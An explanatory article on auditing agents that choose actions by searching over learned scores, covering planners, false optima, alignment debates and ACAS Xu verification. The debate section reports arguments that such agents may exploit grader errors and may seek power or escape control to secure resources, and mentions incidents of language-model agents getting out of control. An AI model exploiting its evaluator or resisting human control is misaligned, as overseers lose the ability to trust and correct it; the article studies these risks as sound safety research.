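# Auditing agents that choose actions by search over a learned score instead of a policy network

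## How an agent can act without a policy network

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a policy is the rule that links each situation an agent can meet to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Engineers usually store this rule as an explicit policy, a neural network that takes in an image or a list of sensor readings and outputs a steering angle or a set of joint movements. Some agents instead have a learned score that can rate any candidate action, and they search for one that scores well each time they have to act. These agents still have a policy, because they do something in every situation, but it is implicit: it exists only as the result of running the search over the score.

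Agents that choose actions by searching over a learned score play chess and Go, push blocks into place with robot arms and pick avoidance manoeuvres for aircraft. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to establish what an agent will do and why, must work from the score, the search procedure and any records the search leaves, because no single network contains the whole rule for choosing actions.

### From a score to an action

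Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, set the two kinds of policy side by side for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Their explicit policy is a function a = F(s), one pass through a network from situation s to action a. Their implicit policy is

π(s) = argminₐ E(s, a)

where E is an energy function: a network that takes the situation and a candidate action together and returns one number, low if the two are compatible and high if they are not. "Argmin" means the action at which that number is lowest. Hold s fixed, let a vary, and the values of E form a surface over the possible actions. This surface is the landscape. For a single steering angle it is a curve on a sheet of paper. For a plan of 25 movements with two coordinates each it has 50 dimensions, and nobody can draw it. A new situation brings a new landscape, although the network's weights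 stay the same.

An agent can also draw its action at random, with good actions more likely than bad ones:

p(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the sum of exp(−E) over all actions, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Lowering an action's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The two formulas are closely related because the action with the lowest energy is also the most probable. *Learning Implicit Priors for Motion Optimization* (Urain, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses this relationship for robot arms. Its objective adds penalties for collisions, distance from the goal and jerky motion, and adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities. An auditor of such a robot can compute each penalty separately for any proposed movement.

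Exact sampling is rarely practical. In *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models*, Mordatch (2018) trained only an energy function and drew samples by Langevin dynamics, a series of noisy steps along the energy's gradient. The samples approach the formula's distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity and their size goes to zero. Mordatch took ten steps and used a separate symbol for the resulting biased distribution. The agent's actual policy is this ten-step distribution, which only approximates the one in the formula.

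### Four kinds of score

Energy functions trained on demonstrations need no reward. A low energy means roughly that the demonstrators would have taken that action. A critic, or Q-function, instead estimates the total future reward after taking an action in a state. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is equivalent to minimizing E = −Q. If there are only five possible actions, a computer can score them all, but it has to search when the action is a continuous movement of an arm.

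Board-game programs search a tree of possible continuations. Networks generate candidate moves and estimate who is winning, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) more often visits branches that look promising. The program then chooses its move based on the finished tree, so the score that determines the move comes partly from the search itself.

The remaining form uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner proposes a sequence of actions and feeds them to the model one at a time, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. The sequence's score is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. In many systems the states are latent, meaning that they are learned vectors that represent the situation inside the model. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "rollout" for a sequence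 that the model predicts and "trajectory" for one that happens in the real environment. The distinction matters for audits because a plan with a perfect rollout can still produce a bad trajectory.

Several of these systems also contain something like a policy. In a game program, the networks that suggest moves form a policy prior, which is a first guess at good actions that guides the search but does not alone determine the choice. Robot planners can have one too. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which learned policies propose candidates or supply the starting point of a search. "No policy" is therefore a matter of degree. An agent effectively has an explicit policy if its planner tries only one candidate and takes it from the prior, whereas the prior makes no difference to the result if the planner examines every possible action. Real systems fall between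 these extremes, and it is worth measuring how often the search selects a different action from the prior's first guess.

### The planner and its budget

The planner is the procedure that searches the landscape and returns an action or a plan. Its search budget is the number of candidates or iterations it may use for one decision. A common planner for continuous actions is the cross-entropy method (CEM). *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces CEM to a 1997 algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events. That algorithm shifted a sampling distribution until the rare event became common. Very good solutions to a hard problem are also rare events, so the same method finds them.

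1. Start with a distribution over plans, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each number in the plan.
2. Draw a batch of candidate plans from it.
3. Score every candidate on the landscape.
4. Keep the best few, called the elites.
5. Set the mean and the spread to those of the elites.
6. Go back to step 2 until the iterations run out, then return a plan.

De Boer and colleagues show how quickly the search narrows. In their toy problem, the target is a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the only feedback is the number of correct digits. The method begins with a probability of one half for a 1 in each position, draws 50 strings and keeps the best tenth. After one round, four of the ten probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. After three rounds, the whole string is right. But in this basic version, a probability of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, so if the best strings in an early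 round had all shared a wrong digit, further search could not have corrected it.

Planners that use robot world models have larger settings. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, describe a released planner that draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and keeps 30 elites. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) gives a total of about 45,000 predictions per planning decision for a planner with the same numbers of samples and iterations, based on 9,000 sequences of five predicted steps each.

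Variants of CEM differ in which plan they return at step 6. The version in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) returns the best candidate among the final elites, while others return the mean of the final distribution. That mean is an average of good plans, and the planner may never have scored it.

Under model predictive control (MPC), an agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first part of the plan, and then plans again from its new situation. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) outlines a version in which the agent executes one action and discards the rest. The agent in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) executes two chunks of its plan and starts the next search from the unused part. Reusing the leftover plan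 saves work, but it makes the next action depend on the previous search as well as the current situation. To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the leftover plan and the random seed as well as the agent's situation at the time.

### One landscape, several actions

A landscape with one dimension is enough to show how much the planner contributes. Let the action be a number from 0 to 10, and suppose that its true cost is 1 + |a − 3|. The best action is 3, with cost 1. The learned energy agrees with this almost everywhere, but training has left a narrow pit at 8:

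E(a) = the smaller of 1 + |a − 3| and 200 × |a − 8|

The action at the bottom of the pit has a learned energy of 0 but a true cost of 6. It is a false optimum, a candidate that has the lowest learned energy but does badly when executed. Its regret, which is its true cost minus that of the best available action, is 5.

| Planner | Action returned | Learned energy | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.001 downhill, starting at 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
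| Steps of 0.001 downhill, starting at 9 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Best of 100 uniform random candidates | near 3 in about nine runs out of ten | about 1 | about 1 |
| Best of 9,000 uniform random candidates | near 8 almost always | near 0 | about 6 |
| One CEM round with 29 elites at 3 and one at 8, returning the mean | 3.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| The same CEM round, returning the best elite | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Every row uses the same weights. The planners that return 8 are better by the learned energy, E, because they find its true minimum. The weak planners do well here because they miss that minimum. If E were more accurate, the order would reverse, and a bigger search budget would find better actions.

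Both effects occur in trained systems. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a frozen world model, DINO-WM, and changed only how CEM draws its candidates. The released planner samples each small movement independently, whereas theirs samples one movement and holds it for the five time steps that the model reads at once. With the same model, cost function and budget, failures in 150 attempts to steer through a door in a wall fell from 13 to 2. More search can also lower the success rate. On the same task, Tian and colleagues found that the success rate of a single plan fell from 0.56 after 11 iterations to 0.39 after 30.

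Planners can also differ in how they use the candidates they have scored. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) finds that its method and CEM update the mean of a bell curve in the same way, except that CEM takes an unweighted average of the top samples. Even so, when Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) ran five planners on shared copies of a model in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, they saw broadly the same trends as they varied how strongly training straightened the model's latent paths. A result obtained with one planner is therefore evidence about another, but it does not replace running the planner that the agent will use.

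### Why rare errors matter

The pit in the example is better than the honest optimum over a stretch only 0.01 wide, one thousandth of the range. A single random action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing there. If N candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^N

This is 9.5% for N = 100, 63% for N = 1,000 and over 99.9% for N = 9,000. Yet over the whole range from 0 to 10, the learned energy is wrong by only 0.018 on average, and the average true cost is 3.9. A developer who tested the score on random actions would correctly report an error of less than half a percent, even though a planner with a large N would pick the bad action nearly every time.

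Pham and Bera argue in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) that optimisation keeps steering the search towards candidates that look better than they are because of the model's errors, even if such errors are rare in the data. They don't attribute this problem to any particular optimiser. Florence and colleagues raise the same worry about energy functions, where a small spurious feature could cause a large change in behaviour.

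Ordinary noise does less damage than a deep pit. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed set of N candidates that are about equally good in reality, with independent Gaussian errors of typical size σ in their scores. The chosen candidate looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). This bias is 3.0σ for 100 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000, so searching 90 times as many candidates increases it by less than half. How fast a landscape becomes unsafe to search therefore depends on how its errors are distributed, which their average does not show.

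None of these figures applies directly to CEM, because its candidates are not independent. Only the first 300 come from the starting distribution, and their chance of hitting a 1-in-1,000 target is 26%. Later candidates depend on the elites. In the CEM round from the table, the single elite at 8 moves the mean to 3.17 and leaves a spread of about 0.9, so the pit is more than five spreads away and the next round will almost certainly miss it. A broader false optimum could contain several elites at once, and then each new round would place more candidates in it. The real rate for a CEM planner with 9,000 candidates could therefore be higher or lower than 99.9%, and it has to be measured by running the planner and executing what it returns.

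### What an auditor can examine

Five parts of such an agent are open to examination, at least for someone with full access.

- The landscape. An auditor can choose any situation and any action and read off the score, including for actions that the agent would never take. If designers built the score as a sum, each term is readable too.
- The world model, if there is one. Its predictions can go up against what really happens. Accuracy alone does not settle whether it is good for planning: Zhu and colleagues found that models with similar average prediction errors over five steps still differed in how often planning with them succeeded.
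- The planner, including its budget, its starting distribution, its random seed and its rule for returning a plan. As the table shows, a change here can alter the action with no change to any network.
- The constraints, meaning limits that the planner must respect whatever the score. A collision cost inside a sum is weaker than a constraint, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Nor is it safe to assume that obvious limits are in force. In the standard set-up of *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, the planner does not clip its candidates to the permitted range of actions.
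- The search trace, a record of the candidates that the planner considered and the scores it gave them. Planners often do not keep one.

It is hard to tell why a decision went wrong without a trace. Jia and colleagues distinguish search failures, where a good plan would have scored better than the planner's candidates but the planner never tried it, from scoring failures, where one of the candidates wrongly scored better than a good plan. They recorded 900 candidates for each decision in a block-pushing task and then scored a plan known to work. In 17 of 20 failures, the known plan scored better than every recorded candidate, so these were search failures, and training the score further would have been the wrong fix.

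Three verbs describe what auditors do with these parts, and people often use them loosely. To inspect is to look at particular cases by querying the landscape at chosen points, replaying a decision, or reading a trace. Inspection establishes facts only about the cases examined.

Verifying an agent means proving that a stated property holds for every situation in a stated set, for instance that no aircraft position within certain bounds leads to a turn towards the intruder. If the agent has only a few possible actions, this requires comparing their scores across the whole set. Verification is harder with a sampling planner, and the proof must specify whether it is about the exact minimum of E or about what the planner returns. A theorem about the exact minimum doesn't cover CEM with 300 samples, which may return something else and may give a different result on the next run.

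Interpreting a network means explaining why it gives the scores it does, in terms a person can understand and test. One tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the position of a block, from the network's internal activations. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone why the network gave them. Even after reading the energy of every action in the example, the auditor still has to find out what in the training data caused the pit in the energy at 8.

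## Does a visible objective make an agent easier to audit?

An auditor who can read a planner's score learns what the agent is searching for, whereas an auditor of an explicit policy has to infer any aim from the agent's actions. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, holds that an agent that optimises stated objectives is controllable by design. Critics reply that nobody knows how to state the right objectives, and that the search will exploit any mistakes in them.

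### LeCun's objective-driven agent

LeCun set out the design in a 2022 position paper. A summary by Wollowski (2024), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which has the same title as the paper, quotes its aim of machines "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives". *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* divides the agent into modules, which *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) also describes:

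- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed sequence of actions.
- The intrinsic cost returns one number for the agent's "discomfort" in a current or predicted state. Engineers wire it in, and training never changes it.
- The trainable critic is a network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.
- The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost.
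- A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

In the paper's examples, the intrinsic cost is low when a legged robot is standing up or when people nearby are joyful, and high when the agent is near a fire or wielding a dangerous tool. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

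LeCun's later talks split the cost into a task objective and guardrails. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, the agent applies a world model M once per step and chooses the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{T−1} that minimise

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T), where s_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)

C is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal. G is the guardrail cost, which applies at every step, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state scores badly even if it ends near the goal. LeCun identifies this procedure with model predictive control and lists tree search and gradient descent among the possible planners. For long tasks, a coarse model plans far ahead and sets subgoals for a more detailed one, with guardrails at each level.

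The slides describe such systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning teaches a language model to respond well to the prompts someone thought to include. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that there will always be a long tail of other prompts. A cost inside the search is appealing because it applies to every decision, including those in situations nobody foresaw.

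LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, reportedly with $1 billion in initial funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). The AMI Labs website describes agents that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". In October 2026, after several incidents in which language-model agents got out of control, including a July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and poor system design. He told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*图灵奖得主杨立昆*, 2026).

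Those incidents don't test LeCun's design, because the agents were language models. If LeCun's diagnosis is right, though, it also counts against relying on a stated objective, because an agent that does exactly what it was asked can still cause harm if the request left something out.

### What the formula leaves open

An auditor who has the formula still needs to know whether the guardrails are terms in a sum, which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh, or constraints. LeCun calls them objective terms in his slides, which fits a sum. AMI Labs uses the phrase "subject to" on its website, which is the usual wording for a constraint.

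Uncertainty raises a similar problem. In LeCun's slides, the agent can plan for either the average case or the worst case when the world model predicts several possible outcomes. If a shortcut reduces the total penalty by 5 but carries a 1% chance of a collision with a penalty of 100, the average collision penalty is only 1. A planner that uses averages therefore takes the shortcut, while a worst-case planner with the same visible objective refuses it.

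The agent also applies its objective to predicted states, which are usually latent. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun argues that search should take place in an abstract representation that leaves out the details the model can't predict. A guardrail can't respond to anything the representation leaves out. If a kitchen robot's latent state doesn't record whether a hand is near the blade, no guardrail can protect the hand. If the state does record it, someone still has to write or train a function that recognises a hand near a blade from a long vector of numbers, and that function can make mistakes too. The cooking robot discussed later has learned constraints of this kind.

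### Giving the search a new target

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests that people could also change an objective they can identify. He considers a neural network that has learned to search internally. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers could find the network's own concept for the target they want, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and point it at that concept. The proposal assumes that the network has a concept close to the human one and that its search is general enough to accept a new target. Wentworth adds that people would still have to choose the right target, and he doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

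Agents with a separate planner already meet part of this condition, because engineers wrote the search. If a robot's score is the distance to a goal state, engineers can change the target by changing the goal vector, without changing the network's weights. A critic is harder to redirect because it estimates one particular reward.

Game programs fall in between. One commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that speeds up its search with heuristics specialised for winning. If someone asked it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has on the board, those heuristics would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

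Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raises a broader doubt about Wentworth's proposal. A computer that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it might generate ten, or a million, and choose the best. Much of the agent's competence would then lie in generating the candidates, and changing the target of the final choice might not change which candidates it generates. Suppose a policy prior has learned to grasp cups, and all ten plans it proposes are grasps. If a new score favours leaving the cup alone, the agent can still only choose the grasp that scores highest.

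Wentworth answers that some heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide for the search, and it works for any other destination too. Shah came to accept that a trained system could have a general search like this, with engineers resetting only its outermost target, but still expected real systems to be more specialised. For an agent with a planner, an auditor can measure the problem directly by changing the goal, leaving the generator unchanged, and counting how often at least one candidate serves the new goal.

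### Who can write the intrinsic cost?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, grants that LeCun's architecture might lead to a controllable agent, but it would need an intrinsic cost that nobody yet knows how to write. Byrnes argues that several of the drives LeCun's paper suggests would make an agent harder to control. If a low battery counts as hunger, an agent that expects people to stop charging it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity could give it similar reasons to escape human control. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because power and resources help with almost any goal.

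The social drives are meant to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is joyful or is praising the robot. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and add its output to the intrinsic cost. Freezing the network meets LeCun's requirement that the cost be immutable, but it doesn't make the ratings accurate for scenes unlike those in the training video. Byrnes imagines a robot that keeps people on a heroin drip because they go on thanking it. In another example, the robot edits films until some odd texture makes the network output an extreme rating for joy.

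The trainable critic adds a second source of error. It learns from the intrinsic costs the agent has encountered so far, but it has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. If it rated one of these plans much too favourably, that plan would be a false optimum. An auditor who has approved every line of the intrinsic cost therefore still has to examine the critic.

Roman Leventov, replying to Byrnes, thinks the architecture could work, but only after a great deal of new science. He suggests adding an "altruism controller", a module that would record how much of each plan's cost comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as battery power. Instrumental terms might normally dominate when a robot plans how to open a cabinet, and social terms when it plans its whole day. An unusual balance would make the agent plan again at a higher level or change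 its configuration. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail, and a robot able to modify itself could tamper with it, as it could with the supposedly immutable cost.

The controller would be a useful audit tool even outside LeCun's architecture, since the separate terms of a sum are easy to log. But it would miss Byrnes's examples, because a plan that fools the network that scores joy would look unusually considerate in the log.

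Leventov also proposes critics that judge whether a plan reflects sound ethics, science and reasoning, while acknowledging that people disagree about all three. Byrnes replies that the difficulty would remain even if only one person's opinion mattered, because it is unclear what code anyone would write. Byrnes's argument is stronger here, because Leventov names the properties a good critic should have but not a way to train one that keeps them under search.

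### Turner's argument against maximising a grader

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, objects to the search itself. Turner calls any procedure that takes a plan and returns a score a "grader". The example is an agent built to make diamonds. The argument has four premises.

1. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's only aim is to find the plan with the highest mark from a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce.
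2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and no grader that people can build is right about all of them.
3. Some of the plans that it misjudges get higher marks than any plan that really makes diamonds.
4. The harder the agent searches, the more likely it is to find one of these plans.

A sufficiently capable agent of this kind will therefore carry out a plan that fools the grader. It doesn't have to tamper with the computer that runs the grader, because the grader already gives some imagined plans the wrong marks. Turner adds that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, with the actor looking for errors that the grader has to avoid.

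Turner's argument depends mostly on its third premise. The pit in the previous section's example satisfies this premise, but small, regular errors might not. Whether the premise holds depends on a property of the score that researchers can measure, at least in small systems, and they have found false optima in robots that plan in latent world models.

Turner objects to only some uses of a grade. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grade, but isn't searching for whatever thought would produce the strongest feeling of fun. Turner would prefer to train an agent that values diamonds directly. The planners discussed here literally fit the first premise, because a CEM planner is guided only by the score. But their plans are much shorter and simpler than the ones that worry Turner, so the danger may be smaller.

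### Shah's reply

Shah accepts that Turner has identified a real problem for agents that search many plans with an explicit score. They disagree about the alternative, an agent that values the goal directly. Somebody has to instil that value, and the process can go wrong similarly. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them, and the agent may come to value pictures. Or the agent may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and fill the world with quartz. In both cases, the agent is still searching hard for the wrong thing, even though it isn't trying to fool a grader.

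Turner answers that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. An agent that cares about diamonds wants to avoid mistakes about diamonds, whereas an agent that cares about a grader's marks benefits when the grader makes such mistakes. Shah responds that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the particular agent using it can't find its errors. The dispute therefore centres on the search budget, and an auditor can't certify a score without specifying which planner will use it.

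Shah also denies that an agent is safe merely because it considers only two or three plans. Whatever generated those plans has already done most of the selecting. In the previous section's example, 100 random candidates usually missed the pit at 8, but a policy prior that had learned to suggest 8 would hit it with a single candidate.

Another way to weaken the search is quantilisation, in which the agent draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of some base distribution of plans. In the same example, with actions spread evenly from 0 to 10, the best tenth consists of a stretch around 3 and a sliver around 8 that makes up 1.5% of that tenth. The average true cost of a draw is about 1.3, compared with about 6 for the best of 9,000 candidates. If the energy had no pit, the average would still be 1.25 instead of the optimum of 1, so quantilisation raises the average cost even when the score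 is accurate. A narrower cut is more dangerous because the sliver makes up about 10% of the best hundredth. Turner asks where the base distribution and the cut-off would come from in a realistic problem, which this example does not show.

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would understand the world and give truthful answers rather than act. Fortune (2026) reports his view that the lack of goals would make it far less prone to hidden agendas and deception. The design in effect keeps a predictor and leaves out the planner. It could suit a scientific adviser, but it doesn't help someone auditing a robot or a collision-avoidance system, whose purpose is to choose actions.

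### Three questions for the cases

Nobody has used LeCun's design to build an agent as capable as those Byrnes and Turner have in mind, so the largest claims on both sides remain untested. Smaller agents can still provide evidence on three questions.

- Does reading the objective predict behaviour? An auditor can write down what the costs and constraints imply for a set of situations, then run the planner and compare. A low success rate would mean that the visible objective leaves out something important, perhaps in the candidate generator or the search budget.
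- Does more search expose faults or exploit them? With the score held fixed, an auditor can raise the budget and track both the learned score and the true result. If the learned score improves while the true result gets worse, the planner is exploiting errors. The same search can expose them before deployment if the auditor runs it in a simulator with a larger budget than the agent will have.
- Can the parts be checked separately? A guardrail may classify real states correctly, and a world model may predict ordinary actions well. The planner can still find an unusual action for which the model wrongly predicts a safe state, and the guardrail will then approve a plan that ends in a collision.

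## ACAS Xu: verifying the choice of the lowest-cost advisory

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which engineers flight-tested on NASA's Ikhana in 2014. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). Each advisory has a cost, and the system picks the lowest, so its policy is implicit. The search is exact because there are only five candidates, so an auditor can ignore search errors and concentrate on the score.

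### From a table to 45 networks

Engineers first computed the costs by dynamic programming, which works backwards from collisions. In outline, the cost of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, for instance of a collision or an unnecessary alert, and P is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum runs over next states and the minimum over the next advisory a′. A state consists of seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a grid of 120 million states with five scores each. The table took up over 2 GB, even after engineers had thinned it by a factor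 of 180. They wanted something below 120 MB that could run on older certified hardware.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table. When they trained it with ordinary squared error, its scores were accurate, but it often chose a different advisory from the table because the best two advisories in a state tend to have similar scores. It reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then penalised errors more heavily if they could change the order of the advisories, such as overestimating the cost of the best one. This raised agreement on turns to 90–94%.

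A single network needed 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced that network with 45 small ones, one for each pairing of a previous advisory with one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, which leaves five inputs per network. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final version had a near mid-air collision in 1.45 of every 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. However, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out that simulations cover only a finite number of encounters and so can't guarantee what the networks do in the others.

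### Turning a requirement into inequalities

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of an early prototype of the 45 networks. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units in six layers. The hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

One of their ten requirements, φ₃, is that the system must never choose clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The first half of the formal version is a box of inputs:

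- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly head-on
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

The second half concerns the scores. Write y with a subscript for each output: COC for clear of conflict, and WL, WR, SL and SR for weak and strong turns to the left and right. Clear of conflict has the lowest score if

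y_COC ≤ y_WL, y_COC ≤ y_WR, y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR

A verifier searches the box for an input that satisfies all four inequalities. Any such input is a counterexample, and if there is none, the requirement holds throughout the box. Other requirements state that the system must always choose a particular advisory, and these are violated if even one other advisory has a lower score. For example, φ₅ requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

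The specification also has to normalize its inputs as the networks expect. The documentation of DNNV, a tool for writing such specifications, shows that this means subtracting a mean from each input and dividing by a range. An auditor who used the wrong mean would get a valid proof about a different set of encounters.

A toy network shows how the search can cover every point in a box. Let d be the distance in thousands of feet, between 1.5 and 1.8, and let there be two hidden units and two scores:

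h₁ = max(0, d − 1) and h₂ = max(0, d − 1.6)

y_COC = 3 − 2h₁ and y_SL = 1.6 − 4h₂

Over this range, y_COC can fall to 1.4 and y_SL can reach 1.6, so these output ranges alone don't show whether clear of conflict can score as low as a strong left turn. The input to the first unit is always positive, so y_COC = 5 − 2d. The second unit can be off or on, and a solver can treat these as separate cases.

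- Off (d ≤ 1.6): y_SL is 1.6, so a counterexample needs 5 − 2d ≤ 1.6, which means d ≥ 1.7. No distance satisfies both conditions.
- On (d ≥ 1.6): y_SL is 8 − 4d, so a counterexample needs 5 − 2d ≤ 8 − 4d, which means d ≤ 1.5. Again no distance fits.

The strong left turn therefore scores lower than clear of conflict at every distance in the range, including those nobody has tested. If the constant in y_SL were 1.9 instead of 1.6, the first case would have a solution, for example at d = 1.6, where clear of conflict would score 1.8 and the strong left turn 1.9.

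### What Reluplex proved

Splitting each of the 300 units into two cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, and treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function. The solver fixes these violations one at a time and splits a unit into cases only after fixing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a unit whose input can't change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that only about 10% of the units had to be split. But the general problem is NP-complete, so some queries may remain slow with any solver.

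| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: distant, much slower intruder; clear of conflict costs at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 held, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| φ₂: same situation; clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 held, 35 failed | 23 hours |
| φ₃: intruder ahead and approaching; never clear of conflict | 42 | all held | 7.8 hours |
| φ₄: slower intruder ahead, moving away; never clear of conflict | 42 | all held | 3.5 hours |
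| φ₅: intruder near, approaching from the left; strong right | 1 | held | 5.4 hours |
| φ₆: intruder sufficiently far away; clear of conflict | 1 | held | 50 hours |
| φ₇: large vertical separation; never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after weak left; weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | failed | 11 hours |
| φ₉: intruder nearby after weak right; strong left | 1 | held | 28 hours |
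| φ₁₀: distant intruder; clear of conflict | 1 | held | 5.5 hours |

Of the two requirements that failed, only φ₈ revealed a real defect in a network. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures of φ₂ were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. The fault was therefore in the requirement. φ₂ also concerns which advisory scores worst, which doesn't affect which one the system picks. For φ₈, the solver found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

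Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A finding that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and it could be wrong because Reluplex rounds numbers in its calculations for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

### Verifiers since Reluplex

Researchers still build on the method, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which is about networks for images. The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list 186 ACAS Xu queries in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers limited each query to 116 seconds so that the whole set would fit into six hours. All seven ranked tools entered this benchmark. Reluplex averaged 11 minutes per network on φ₃ and needed 50 hours for φ₆, but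 the 116-second limit doesn't measure how fast the competing tools are.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs, mostly on GPUs. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. ACAS Xu is now one of the competition's smaller benchmarks, with about 13,000 parameters per network, compared with 138 million for the largest. One new benchmark rewrites older networks, including those of ACAS Xu, to make the same requirements harder to verify. Its designers argue that many existing queries are too easy or too hard for comparing modern tools.

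The competition also tests the verifiers for errors. In one benchmark, every requirement is false and the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Even a correct proof of φ₃ is weak evidence that aircraft will stay apart. In the input box it covers, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally. Whether the aircraft get this close depends on decisions the system made much earlier.

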